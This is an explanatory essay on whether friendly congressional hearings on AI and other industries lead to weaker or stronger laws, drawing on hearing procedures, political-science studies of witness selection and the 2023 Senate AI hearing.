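# Do Friendly Congressional Hearings on AI Lead to Weaker or Stronger Legislation?

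## Congressional hearings and the terms of the question

At a congressional hearing, a committee of the US House or Senate hears from and questions invited witnesses, usually in public. Committees hold hearings to gather information for new laws, check on federal agencies, investigate wrongdoing and, in the Senate, examine the president's nominees. In 2021 and 2022, Senate committees met 1,470 times for hearings and business meetings, according to Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank. Senators introduced 5,428 bills and joint resolutions in those two years, and the Senate passed 490.

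In some hearings, members thank executives of the industry under discussion and ask what they would like from government. In others, members come close to scolding them publicly. Testing the natural suspicion that friendly hearings lead to weak laws requires care with terms, because "friendly" can mean two different things, a law can be weak in several ways, and most bills never become law.

### How a hearing comes about

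The chair of a committee, always a member of the majority party, decides which bills and problems the committee takes up. Staff then plan the hearings. *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, includes a preparation checklist that starts with a memo to the chair. The memo covers the scope of the hearing, possible witnesses, political considerations and the expected outcome, which may be preparing legislation or just the hearing itself. A chair who reads such a memo has a fair idea, before anyone testifies, whether a bill should follow.

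Witnesses need an invitation to testify. Most accept gladly because a hearing gives them a public platform, and a committee can subpoena those who refuse. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to arranging witnesses, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), but they may invite only people with one point of view. A hearing is one-sided if nearly all its witnesses support the same position.

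The minority party has a safeguard against this. House rules entitle its members on a committee to call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, if a majority of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations. Members seldom invoke the rule. The Congressional Research Service, in *House Committee Hearings* (2025), calls the House version, which dates from a 1970 reform act, a "backstop" because the majority normally negotiates and invites some minority witnesses, and the minority can use the rule if the majority refuses. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee did so in April 2017 and got a second day of hearings on a bill, two days after the first. Even then, the chair sets the date and place and decides whether the witnesses appear singly or as a panel, and the majority may add another day with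 more witnesses of its own, so a chair who wants mostly friendly witnesses can usually get them.

Each witness submits a written statement beforehand, at least a day ahead in the Senate, and summarizes it aloud in a few minutes. Members then take turns asking questions, for five minutes each in the House. Staff often draft those questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). A harsh exchange can therefore be as planned as the witness list.

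House witnesses from outside government must also disclose related federal grants and contracts, payments from foreign governments, and any post as director, officer or adviser of an organization with a stake in the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The list does not include research money from private companies. A professor whose laboratory depends on industry grants may therefore appear in the record simply as a professor, so counts of witnesses by type can miss the industry funding.

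### From the hearing to a law

No rule requires a committee to act on a bill after a hearing, and a bill can advance without one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). If the chair wants to move a bill, the committee holds a markup, the session in which members amend the text and vote on it. The chair normally chooses the starting text, which may be a new draft instead of the bill the witnesses discussed, and members can replace all of it with a substitute. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to vote for the bill. After approving a bill, the committee sends it to its full chamber, often with a committee report that explains the provisions and gives the recorded votes and a cost estimate.

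In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. Most of those go through a fast procedure that allows forty minutes of debate and no floor amendments but needs a two-thirds vote. The House sets separate terms for each of the rest, which need only a simple majority. Senators can prolong debate almost without limit, so a contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before a simple majority can pass it. Both chambers must agree to the same text, which they reach by trading amendments or by sending members to a conference committee to write a compromise. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, and seldom does.

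A hearing thus comes early in a long series of decisions, most of which other people make. Forty-one senators can block a committee's bill on the floor, however friendly its hearing was. Within the committee, though, the chair has the main say over both the witnesses and the text. If a chair who already wants a light law invites agreeable witnesses and then puts a light bill into markup, the hearing and the law will match without one having caused the other. This selection effect could distort any comparison between hearings and laws.

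### Hearings with and without a bill

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts hearings into legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings, and counts some as legislative even if no one has introduced a bill yet. A narrower definition works better for tracing hearings to laws, with legislative hearings being those on a specific bill and nonlegislative hearings being those on a problem, an industry or an agency, with no bill before the committee.

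Researchers define legislative hearings differently. In *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2023) describe a database of hearings since 1946 that marks a "referral hearing" when the record mentions a bill by number or name, and excludes hearings on draft legislation. The Lugar Center's *Category Descriptions*, written for an index of congressional oversight, treat a hearing as legislative even when the legislation is "still on the drawing board". A hearing on a circulated draft would therefore count as legislative in the Lugar Center's index but not as a referral hearing in the database.

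If a hearing is about a bill, a researcher can check whether the committee changed the bill and whether it passed. Otherwise, the researcher has to judge which later bills, if any, were connected to the hearing. The witnesses also differ. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, studied 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018 and found that committees invite more people from universities, think tanks and federal agencies when no bill is before them, and more from trade associations, labor unions and membership groups when there is one. Investigative hearings usually concern alleged wrongdoing and tend to be more confrontational. Anyone who studies all hearings together may therefore find that harsh ones produce fewer laws simply because many of them were never about a bill.

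### What makes a hearing friendly

Tone is how supportive or adversarial the members' statements and questions are. Witness mix is the shares of witnesses from industry, government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and the affected public. A hearing is friendly if members mostly praise or agree with industry witnesses, or if most witnesses share the industry's position. It is hostile if members mostly accuse or press industry witnesses, or if most witnesses are critics of the industry or people it has harmed.

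The "or" in these definitions matters because tone and witness mix can point in opposite directions. If a committee invites only four drug company chief executives and demands to know why they raised their prices, the tone is hostile, but the witness mix is friendly to the industry, and no other witnesses are there to propose legislation. If another committee invites three pediatricians and a bereaved parent to talk about a dangerous crib and thanks each of them warmly, the tone is friendly, but the manufacturer has no ally at the witness table. Software that measured only politeness would rate the crib hearing as the friendlier of the two. A claim about friendly hearings therefore has to specify whether it means tone or witness mix.

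A witness's employer is also an imperfect guide to their position, since an executive may ask for regulation and a professor may oppose it. Ban and colleagues sorted 755,540 witnesses into 18 types by affiliation, partly because they could not reliably establish the ideology of so many people. Large datasets of this kind record witnesses' affiliations but not their policy positions.

A hearing's tone is hard to define because committee members do not all treat a witness the same way. If ten members of one party praise a witness and eight of the other attack, the average tone is near neutral even though none of them was neutral. Some of the attacks may be grandstanding, which means using a hearing to send a message to voters rather than to gather information, and a senator who grandstands may have no bill in mind.

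### How strong is a law?

The strength of a law depends on how many actors it covers, how much it requires of them, how it is enforced, and whether it blocks stricter state or local rules. Under preemption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. State legislatures can do the same to their cities. Companies that sell nationwide often favor preemption because it gives them one set of rules instead of fifty. It can leave people with less protection if the federal rule is looser than the state rule it displaces.

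A scale gives each of the four parts 0 to 3 points, much as public health researchers have rated state smoking laws. More points mean a stricter law, so a law that blocks no state laws gets 3 for preemption.

| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Binds no company | A few companies, or one product | Most large companies, with wide exemptions | Nearly everyone in the business |
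| Duties | None, or voluntary steps | Publishing or reporting information | Specific safeguards, such as testing | Bans, or official approval before sale |
| Enforcement | No penalty | Small fines, or fines only after a chance to comply | Large fines from an agency | Agency fines plus lawsuits by states or injured people |
| Preemption | Blocks all state and local rules on the subject | Blocks most of them | Blocks them on a few points | Leaves states and cities free to be stricter |

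A law counts as strong if it scores at least 8 of the 12 points, including at least 2 for duties and 2 for enforcement, and as weak otherwise. The minimums for duties and enforcement are needed because a law that requires almost nothing still gets 3 points for leaving the states alone. The four scores are weighted equally for convenience. A strict federal law that blocks every state rule scores 9 and counts as strong, though people in a state with tougher rules might disagree, so the four scores should always be reported with the total.

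As introduced, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, an invented bill, covers every company that offers companion chatbots to minors (3). It requires age checks and safety tests (2). A federal agency can impose fines and parents can sue (3), and states may pass stricter laws (3). The total is 11, which makes it a strong bill. The committee then holds a hearing, mostly with company witnesses, and the chair brings a substitute to the markup. The new text exempts companies with fewer than a million users (2) and replaces the safety tests and age checks with a published safety plan (1). It drops the parents' right to sue and gives companies ninety days to correct a violation before any fine (1). It also blocks all state laws on companion chatbots (0). The total is now 4. Without the preemption clause it would be 7, which is still weak, but the difference would matter a lot to a parent in a state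 with a tough chatbot law.

### Why "no law" is an outcome of its own

Suppose the substitute then fails in the Senate because it lacks sixty votes. Scoring that result as a 0 would be a mistake, because state laws stay in force without a federal law, whereas the weak law would have overridden them. A family in a state with strict rules might rank a strong law first, no law second and the weak law last, while a family in a state with no rules might well put the weak law second.

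Failure is also by far the most common result for a bill. In the first 14½ months of the Congress that began in January 2025, members introduced 14,273 pieces of legislation and enacted 79, about one in 180, according to GovTrack figures reported by the Pittsburgh news site TribLive. This rate slightly understates their success, because Congress folds the text of some bills into others. The National Archives' *119th Congress* list has 72 public laws for the first session. Lewallen's *Committees and the Decline of Lawmaking in Congress* links the fall in lawmaking to party leaders' growing control of the agenda, which leaves a committee less able to turn even a successful hearing into a statute.

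Leaving out hearings that led to no law can reverse a finding. Suppose twenty friendly hearings lead to six weak laws, and twenty hostile ones lead to two strong laws. Among the eight laws, hostile hearings are perfectly associated with stronger legislation. But eighteen of the hostile hearings led to nothing, compared with fourteen of the friendly ones. Whether hostility worked depends on how much two strong laws are worth against six weak ones, and a dataset of enacted laws doesn't show this trade-off.

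An industry that is content with the present rules doesn't need a weak law. It benefits if Congress passes nothing, which is the more likely outcome. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a study of 98 policy issues, found that sixty percent of recent lobbying campaigns had failed to change policy, and that the Washington system leans heavily toward the status quo. But an industry that faces a growing number of strict state laws may prefer a weak federal law that preempts them to no federal law at all.

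### The puzzle of May 2023

All of this assumes that industry wants light rules. On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an IBM executive, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of current AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, records the chair, Richard Blumenthal, telling Altman that he had been "very constructive" in calling attention to the technology's pitfalls as well as its promise. Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a certain threshold of capability. The tone toward him was friendly and two of the three witnesses came from companies, yet a licensing rule would score 3 points for duties on the scale above. It might score only 1 for coverage, since few companies build models that powerful. After hearing Altman, senators could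 have written a strong law along the lines he suggested, let the companies settle the details, or concluded that an industry so willing to be regulated did not urgently need it.

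## Five ways a friendly hearing could affect a bill

A senator who heard Altman ask for licensing could have taken the request as useful advice, a warning that AI was dangerous, or an opening offer, and these readings lead to different bills. Work in political science and economics suggests five ways a friendly hearing could affect whether a law passes and what it says. The hearing may supply information, spread the industry's account of the problem, or win the industry's consent to a bill. It may deny members the publicity of a hostile hearing, which can serve as a substitute for legislation. Or it may only reveal what the chair had already decided, in which case its tone doesn't affect the bill.

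### Information

Members of Congress vote on many subjects they know little about. In his 1991 book *Information and Legislative Organization*, Krehbiel argues that Congress organizes its committees largely to build expertise, contrary to the common view that Congress is set up mainly for members to trade favors.

*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) models a committee that can put in the work to learn exactly what a policy would do. The rest of the chamber can see whether the committee did the work, but not what it learned. If the committee wants something different from the chamber, other members suspect it of using its knowledge selectively, so they amend or reject its bill. The committee expects this and has less reason to learn anything. The chamber can restore the incentive by giving up its right to amend, which leaves members a choice between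 the committee's bill and current law. In the model, this benefits the chamber unless the two sides want very different things or expertise takes too much effort to acquire.

In a friendly hearing, the information route would start with company engineers explaining how a product works, which safety tests exist and what they cost. Staff would then write these details into the bill, and other members would accept the text because they think the committee understood the subject. If this happens, friendly hearings should lead to more laws, and possibly stronger ones. A committee that knows of a workable test can require it, which earns 2 points for duties, while a committee that doesn't may settle for a published report, which earns 1. But other members have to trust the committee, and those who think it shares the industry's aims may learn little from friendly company testimony.

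The committee may not be the main audience for a hearing. In *Information and Congressional Hearings*, Diermeier and Feddersen (1998) note that committee members often seem unmoved by testimony. They show that a hearing can still inform the floor, even if the committee holds extreme views, as long as hearings take time or resources and the testimony has some real content. In *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, Krishna (2001) finds that a committee with varied preferences can pass on everything it knows even if the floor is free to amend, while a like-minded committee cannot. If the same holds for witnesses, a one-sided hearing is a poor way to inform Congress.

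The evidence for a link between friendliness and information is thin. Eldes, Fong and Lowande, in *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, had congressional staff judge exchanges at oversight hearings and found that members of the president's party were less confrontational but revealed no more and no less information. Those witnesses answered for government agencies, though, and a company can more easily keep its secrets. Industry also doesn't always bring the most evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments sent to federal agencies about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study counted citations, so it would miss an engineer's firsthand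 account of how a system fails, which a committee might most want from a company.

### Framing

Testimony can also change what members think the problem is. The natural remedy for a privacy problem is a consent form if witnesses describe it as a lack of consumer choice, but a limit on collection if they describe it as excessive collection of data. A member who adopts the industry's description can write a weak bill in good faith, without any bargain or favor. Framing should therefore lead to weak laws, or to none if members come to think the problem will solve itself. It should also make a weak law easier to pass, since members of both parties share the same view of the problem.

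An essay in ProMarket argues that regulation mostly depends on whether regulators believe a rule will do good, so it matters what information reaches them and whom they find credible.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this pattern in six hearings held in 2023 and 2024 by the Senate subcommittee that heard Altman. Leach identified three ideas that senators took up from company witnesses: AI will bring enormous benefits, its spread is inevitable, and American companies must lead it. The senators dropped some of the witnesses' caution. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or address climate change, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also dismissed the pause in AI development that some experts had called for, saying it wasn't going to happen.

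Shared language doesn't prove that senators got it from the industry, however. Leach quotes a vice president of the chip company Nvidia saying that the AI genie is "already out of the bottle" and Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the Nvidia executive at the third. The largest estimate of AI's benefits that Leach quotes, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause. To show that the witnesses' framing influenced legislation, a researcher would need to know how senators talked about AI before the witnesses testified and whether their bills followed the new language.

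### Consent

An industry that can block a bill can also trade its support for changes to it. Because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, a few senators can stop it when major employers in their states object. The chair asks what the companies could accept, they endorse a federal law at a friendly hearing, and the committee adds an exemption or a preemption clause in markup. If bills follow this route, friendly hearings should lead to more laws, but ones with narrow coverage or a low score for preemption.

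Companies may also want regulation because it can benefit them. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He wrote that an industry may seek subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Subsidies attract new companies that take a share of the money, so an industry may prefer licensing rules that keep newcomers out and protect existing companies' profits. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

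In the 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where railroads hauled freight over longer distances and had less to fear from trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that this pattern could have arisen without railroad influence, since long rail hauls may just indicate a thinly populated state, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. They add that much of the environmental and consumer regulation of the same era passed despite industry opposition.

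Scholars now call this kind of industry control regulatory capture, a term that doesn't appear in Stigler's article. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from new technology may make capture more likely, especially if a few rich companies know far more than the government.

Regulatory capture makes it harder to rate a law as weak or strong, because a strict AI licensing law could still suit the largest companies if it kept out competitors. Altman's testimony only partly supports this suspicion. According to VentureBeat, Altman told Booker that having few companies at the cutting edge had benefits, since the government would have fewer to watch. But Altman also asked senators not to hold back smaller companies, open-source models and researchers. A threshold that exempts small companies wouldn't keep them out until they grew past it, so the effect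 of Altman's proposal on competition would depend on where Congress set the threshold and which companies above it got licenses.

### How much to learn from a company that asks for rules

Ignoring industry witnesses because they have their own interests can be a mistake. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may do better to consult advisers with a known leaning than neutral ones, even if neutral advice is at least as easy to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains that when advisers recommend the opposite of what their bias would suggest, they give a warning that a neutral adviser can't. An oil company's call for stricter drilling rules should worry a senator more than the same call from an environmental group.

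Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on this. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a product is dangerous. Companies dislike regulation, so they ask for it with probability 0.5 if the product is dangerous and only 0.1 if it is safe. The committee then hears them ask. The probability that the product is dangerous is now

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68.

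Now suppose the companies have other reasons to ask. They may want to keep out rivals, override state laws or look responsible. They ask with probability 0.8 if the product is dangerous and 0.7 if it is safe:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.73 ≈ 0.33.

The same request more than doubles the committee's estimate in the first case. It barely changes the estimate in the second, because companies would probably have asked anyway.

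A neutral expert can also be less useful than the reluctant companies. Suppose the committee will act only if the probability of danger reaches 0.6. If an expert who is right 75 percent of the time says the product is dangerous, the committee's estimate rises to 0.225 / 0.4, or about 0.56, which isn't enough. The committee won't act if the expert says the product is safe either, so the advice can't change its decision. The reluctant companies' request can, because it raises the estimate to 0.68.

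Senators in May 2023 seem to have thought they were in the first case. TIME reported that Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". But TIME also noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had asked Congress in 2020 for a more active role for regulators, and that Google and Microsoft welcomed AI regulation in public while lobbying against the strictest parts of the European Union's AI law. Because such requests are common, a general call for regulation should not change a committee's estimate much. A request for a particular rule that would cost the company a lot should count for more, since a company with nothing to worry about has less reason to make it.

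A committee that reads too much into a company's friendly request for regulation may write a strong law for a safe product, while one that dismisses every such request as lobbying may pass nothing when the product is dangerous. Committees can learn much more from what companies would lose under the rule they propose than from how politely they testify.

### Substitution, and the case for hostility

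A hostile hearing can satisfy voters' demand for a law without producing one. When voters are angry about an industry, members can show they are taking a stand by attacking its executives on camera. The pressure then fades, and no one has to work out a bill. If this is common, hostile hearings should lead to laws less often than friendly ones.

In *Congress* (1974), Mayhew explains members' behavior by their wish for reelection. Members advertise their names, claim credit for benefits such as a local dam, and take positions, which means making public judgments that voters or interest groups will like. Credit for a major law is hard to claim because voters doubt that one member out of 535 caused it, but to take a position, a member only has to state it. Mayhew calls the position taker "a speaker rather than a doer". One House member found that voters at home ignored the member's sponsorship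 of a bill, and began stressing support for the bill instead.

Later work gives some support to the idea that speeches win votes. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park found that members tended to win a larger share of the vote after a Congress in which they grandstanded more than they had before, according to Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021). This doesn't show that members who grandstand do less legislating. Position-taking can also be friendly. A member whose district depends on a car factory may win votes by praising the company's chief executive.

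A rival claim is that hostile hearings lead to more laws and stronger ones. On this view, a harsh hearing draws reporters and voters to a neglected problem, members who had ignored it fear the consequences of doing nothing, and the disgraced industry has less to bargain with. In one of Mayhew's examples, fear of voters moved a bill. In 1937 a minimum wage bill was stuck in the House Rules Committee. After two candidates who had campaigned for it won Senate primaries in Florida and Alabama, House members rushed to sign a petition to bring it to the floor, and it later passed. Elections caused that rush, so a hearing would have to frighten members nearly as much to have the same effect.

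The disagreement is about how long attention lasts after a hearing. Hostility may produce a law if attention lasts through the months of markup and floor negotiation, but if it fades within a week, members have their video clips and little reason to continue. Members may also want a law but be unable to agree on one. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told VentureBeat that years of loud calls to regulate social media had failed because of national division. In that case, hostile hearings and the lack of a law would occur together, but the hearings would not be a substitute for legislation.

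### Selection

The last possibility is a selection effect, in which the chair picks both the witnesses and the outcome, and the hearing's tone has no effect on the bill. Tone would still predict the outcome well, because both would reflect the chair's choices. *Reclaiming the Congressional Hearing*, an essay addressed to legislators, says openly that hearings serve the majority party's political and policy goals.

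Theories of advice suggest that even this signal is unclear. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extends Calvert's model to a policymaker who must also persuade a parliament. The policymaker should pick a like-minded adviser to learn, but may need one closer to the middle of the parliament to persuade it.

Suppose a project's benefit is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The chair values the project at 0.4 more than its benefit, and the typical floor member values it at 0.4 less. A witness who shares the chair's leaning recommends the project whenever the benefit is above −0.4. The average benefit in those cases is 0.3, which is below the 0.4 the floor member needs. A neutral witness recommends it only when the benefit is above zero, where the average is 0.5, so the floor member agrees. A chair who wants to pass a light-touch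 bill through a doubtful Senate may therefore want a consumer advocate to testify. A panel of only companies may mean that the chair expects an easy vote or no vote at all.

An industry-heavy panel also does not prove that the chair agrees with the industry. In the model in *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow and colleagues, 2025), a leader can consult a loyal adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may drop the loyal one to keep the informed one truthful. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* adds a political motive by treating an invitation to an advocate as a way for a member to posture.

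### Telling the routes apart

Several of these routes can operate in the same hearing. A chair may favor a light law, learn something useful from the companies and trade an exemption for their support. A friendly hearing followed by a weak law fits framing, consent and selection equally well, so the result alone cannot distinguish them. Bosley, Esterling and Park, who tried their method on a single nuclear waste bill in *From Debate to Statute* (2026), suggest looking at which parts of a bill change. Testimony should affect technical provisions if committees gather information, and nonbinding symbolic statements if they mainly take positions. The timing of drafts, endorsements and news coverage would help distinguish the other routes.

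| Route | Predicted outcome | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | More laws after friendly hearings, with more specific duties | Technical details first raised in testimony appear in the next draft | Hostile hearings yield as much usable detail |
| Framing | Weak laws or no law after friendly hearings | Members start using the industry's account after the hearing, and their bills follow it | Members already talked that way, or other witnesses said the same |
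| Consent | More laws after friendly hearings, with exemptions or preemption | Companies endorse the bill as those clauses go in | The law passes over the industry's objections, or without concessions |
| Substitution | No law after hostile hearings | Members who got the most publicity drop the subject as coverage fades | The same members keep pushing a bill, and division blocks it |
| Selection | The law, or lack of one, matches the chair's earlier position | A draft from before the hearing closely matches the final text | Chairs with the same starting position get different results after friendly and hostile hearings |
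| Rival claim: hostility forces action | More laws and stronger ones after hostile hearings | Coverage rises after the hearing, and a stalled bill then gains votes | Coverage and support were already rising before it |

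## How committees choose their witnesses

If chairs pick witnesses to support a law they already want, witness lists should change with a committee's aims and the party in charge. Political scientists' counts of who testified over six decades partly confirm this, but the changes are smaller than a cynic might expect. The counts also don't cover some of the ways a chair can favor one side.

### Who testifies

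Ban and colleagues built the largest of these databases from ProQuest Congressional, a commercial archive of congressional documents. To sort the witnesses, they first compiled 1,063,223 names of organizations and employers from lobbying registrations, records of political donations, a list of federal agencies, a directory of groups active in Washington and a list of foreign governments. They gave each name a type, then matched the witnesses to the list, partly with software and partly by hand. Excluding the roughly 3 percent of witnesses with no recorded affiliation left 732,021. *Hearings on the Hill*, the 2024 book by Ban, Park and You that grew out of the article, gives slightly different totals of 731,810 witnesses at 74,077 hearings from 1961 to 2018.

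Federal officials make up a quarter of all witnesses. State and local governments account for 10.6 percent, companies for 8.9, think tanks and universities for 8.5, and trade associations for 6.5. Fewer than 3 percent are private citizens. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together make up 17 percent, so a panel of mostly industry witnesses is far from average.

The 17 percent figure probably understates the share of witnesses who represent business. The American Hospital Association is classified as health care, and lawyers and lobbyists have their own category even when businesses pay them.

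The number of witnesses has fallen steeply. The House heard 29,665 in the Congress that began in 1977, and the Senate's peak was 17,027 in the one that began in 1973. Recent Congresses have heard about a fifth of the peak number, although the records for 2017 and 2018 were incomplete. Ban and colleagues point to the reforms of 1974, which led to more subcommittees, and those of 1995, which reduced their number. They also suggest that party leaders have taken power from committee chairs and that members spend more time raising money. Federal officials have been the largest group of witnesses throughout. The share from think tanks and universities has slowly grown, while the shares from membership associations and local governments have fallen.

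Witnesses also vary widely by committee. Officials dominate hearings on the armed services, foreign affairs and veterans, while business witnesses are more common at the committees on agriculture, banking, energy and commerce, and small business. The latter committees deal with industry all the time, and companies know the subject. Comparing the banking committee's witnesses with the veterans' committee's would therefore reveal little about what either chair wanted, so it is more useful to compare hearings held by the same committee.

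### How the bill and the majority change the list

Ban and colleagues used about 31,000 House hearings to estimate how the witness mix changes when a bill is before the committee, holding constant the committee, the broad issue and the two-year Congress. They did the same for divided government, in which the House majority and the president belong to different parties, and for Democratic control of the House. The table gives the changes in percentage points. "No clear change" means the estimate could easily be due to chance.

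| | Federal officials | Think tanks and universities | Companies | Trade associations | Labor unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of witnesses (%) | 34.8 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Hearing on a specific bill | −7.6 | −1.9 | −1.6 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| Divided government | −2.6 | +2.2 | No clear change | No clear change | −0.4 |
| Democratic House majority | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | −1.2 | +0.3 |

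Legislative hearings have about two more witnesses than nonlegislative ones and draw them from more kinds of organizations. The share of witnesses representing business is nearly the same in both, because trade associations gain about as much as companies lose. Ban and colleagues think committees considering a bill want to know who will support it and who will oppose it. A trade association can speak for a whole industry, so it is the natural witness if the committee wants the industry's consent.

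The effect of divided government is the clearest sign that politics shapes the witness list. A majority that opposes the president has reason to limit the influence of the president's appointees, even though federal officials know the most about how a law would work in practice. Under divided government, the share of witnesses who are federal officials is about 2.9 percentage points lower on issues the president stresses in State of the Union addresses and 1.3 points lower on other issues. Committees replace these officials with outside researchers and witnesses from Congress itself, such as the Congressional Budget Office, but they don't measurably replace them with business witnesses.

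Party control has only a small effect on which witnesses committees invite. Under a Democratic majority, trade associations' share of witnesses falls by about a fifth and unions' share rises slightly, which fits the party's ties to labor. With about ten witnesses at an average House hearing, that is roughly one fewer trade association witness every eight or nine hearings. If Republican chairs are friendlier to industry, inviting more industry witnesses is not the main way they show it.

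The effect could be stronger than the data show, for two reasons. To exclude oversight and investigative hearings, Ban and colleagues dropped any hearing whose description contained a word from a list that includes "impact", "information" and "examination". This could easily have removed hearings where leading companies testified about the impact of a new technology with no bill before the committee. A chair can also favor one side without changing the mix of witness types, for instance by inviting a professor who opposes regulation instead of one who wants more of it.

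### When committees want experts

Witnesses also differ in how much evidence they offer. Ban and colleagues scored testimony at House hearings between 1997 and 2016 by the share of words that matched 134 stems suggesting analysis, such as "data", "cost" and "percent". Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups lowest. In a typical testimony of 1,923 words, officials used about 32 more of these words than citizens did. The scores had a moderate correlation of 0.6 with human judgments of sample passages. But they measure vocabulary rather than truth, and one of the highest went to a witness who was asking whether a member meant "higher costs overall". In the book, Ban and colleagues add that testimony contains less analysis as committees become more polarized.

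According to Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, committees turn to professors most when a subject is new to them. Professors win promotion by publishing original work for other scholars, so some study a problem years before Congress notices it. Think tanks and agencies need politicians to use their work, so they have less reason to study a subject before politicians are interested in it. Once they do study it, their reports are easier for busy staffers to read, so professors' share of witnesses should fall.

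To test this, Dye compared the summary of each hearing from 1969 to 2021 with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. Dye counted the words that had never appeared before, measured how common the summary's words had been, and used software to estimate how much its meaning differed from that of recent hearings. Dye then identified 22,747 witnesses who were researchers at major research universities, leaving out presidents, deans and other administrators.

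All three measures gave the same result, most clearly the measure of meaning. By that measure, the odds that a given witness is an academic are about 43 percent higher at a fairly novel hearing (one standard deviation above the average) than at a fairly familiar one (one standard deviation below). In Dye's example, the House Science Committee, this adds about six percentage points to the academic share of witnesses. At most hearings it would add much less. Academics appear at only 21 percent of hearings and make up 18 percent of the panel when they do, so their average share is about 4 percent, and a 43 percent rise in the odds would lift it to between 5 and 6 percent.

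Think tanks and federal agencies made up smaller shares of the witnesses at novel hearings, so committees were not simply looking for more experts of every kind. Dye did not run this test for companies or trade associations, so it is unclear whether they fill the seats that professors lose. Counting new words is also a rough way to measure novelty, since a summary could score as novel because it names an unfamiliar town. The measure of meaning is less prone to this problem. The academic share did not clearly depend on whether the chair was a Democrat.

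Timing can also make some witnesses look ineffective. Professors and company executives are more common at hearings held before there is a bill, so hearings with many of them would rarely lead to a law, however useful their testimony.

Committees also need help to find experts. The Office of Technology Assessment, created by Congress in 1972, studied new technologies at the request of committees, and its staff helped them sort through competing scientific advice. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House ended its funding. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most, Energy and Commerce and the Science Committee, with the others. Researchers had made up about 7.3 percent of witnesses before the closure. Relative to the other committees, the share of researchers among witnesses at these two committees fell by 4.6 percentage points in the first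 Congress after the closure, 1.7 in the second and 3.7 in the third.

The closure may not explain the whole drop, because the affected group had only two committees and anything else that happened to them in 1995 could account for part of it. The same reforms cut staff, who find and prepare witnesses, on every House committee. Ban and colleagues therefore could not estimate the effect of the staff cuts separately, but they suggest that losing staff kept the two committees from finding scientists on their own. In 2019 Eddie Bernice Johnson, then chair of the Science Committee, said that "committee staff are not a replacement for OTA". The comparison also doesn't show who took the researchers' places, so it isn't evidence that lobbyists did.

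Environmental groups follow a different pattern from professors. *Greening the Congressional record* (Ganz and Soule 2019) covers every House hearing on environmental protection from 1988 to 2014 and every organization that testified. On average, about one more environmental group testified when the committee was considering a specific bill than when it was exploring or investigating a problem. The increase was smaller for other kinds of organizations. Ganz and Soule conclude that environmental groups' scientific expertise gives them privileged access when members are writing laws.

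Their own example allows for another explanation. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning*, a summary of the study by its authors, contrasts two 2011 hearings of the House Natural Resources Committee. In July, the committee considered three bills to renew conservation programs for tigers, rhinos, apes and turtles, and four of the six witnesses came from what the study counts as environmental groups. In September, with no bill before it, the committee discussed oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge and heard from witnesses including an environmental group, a labor union and a trucking company that served the oil industry.

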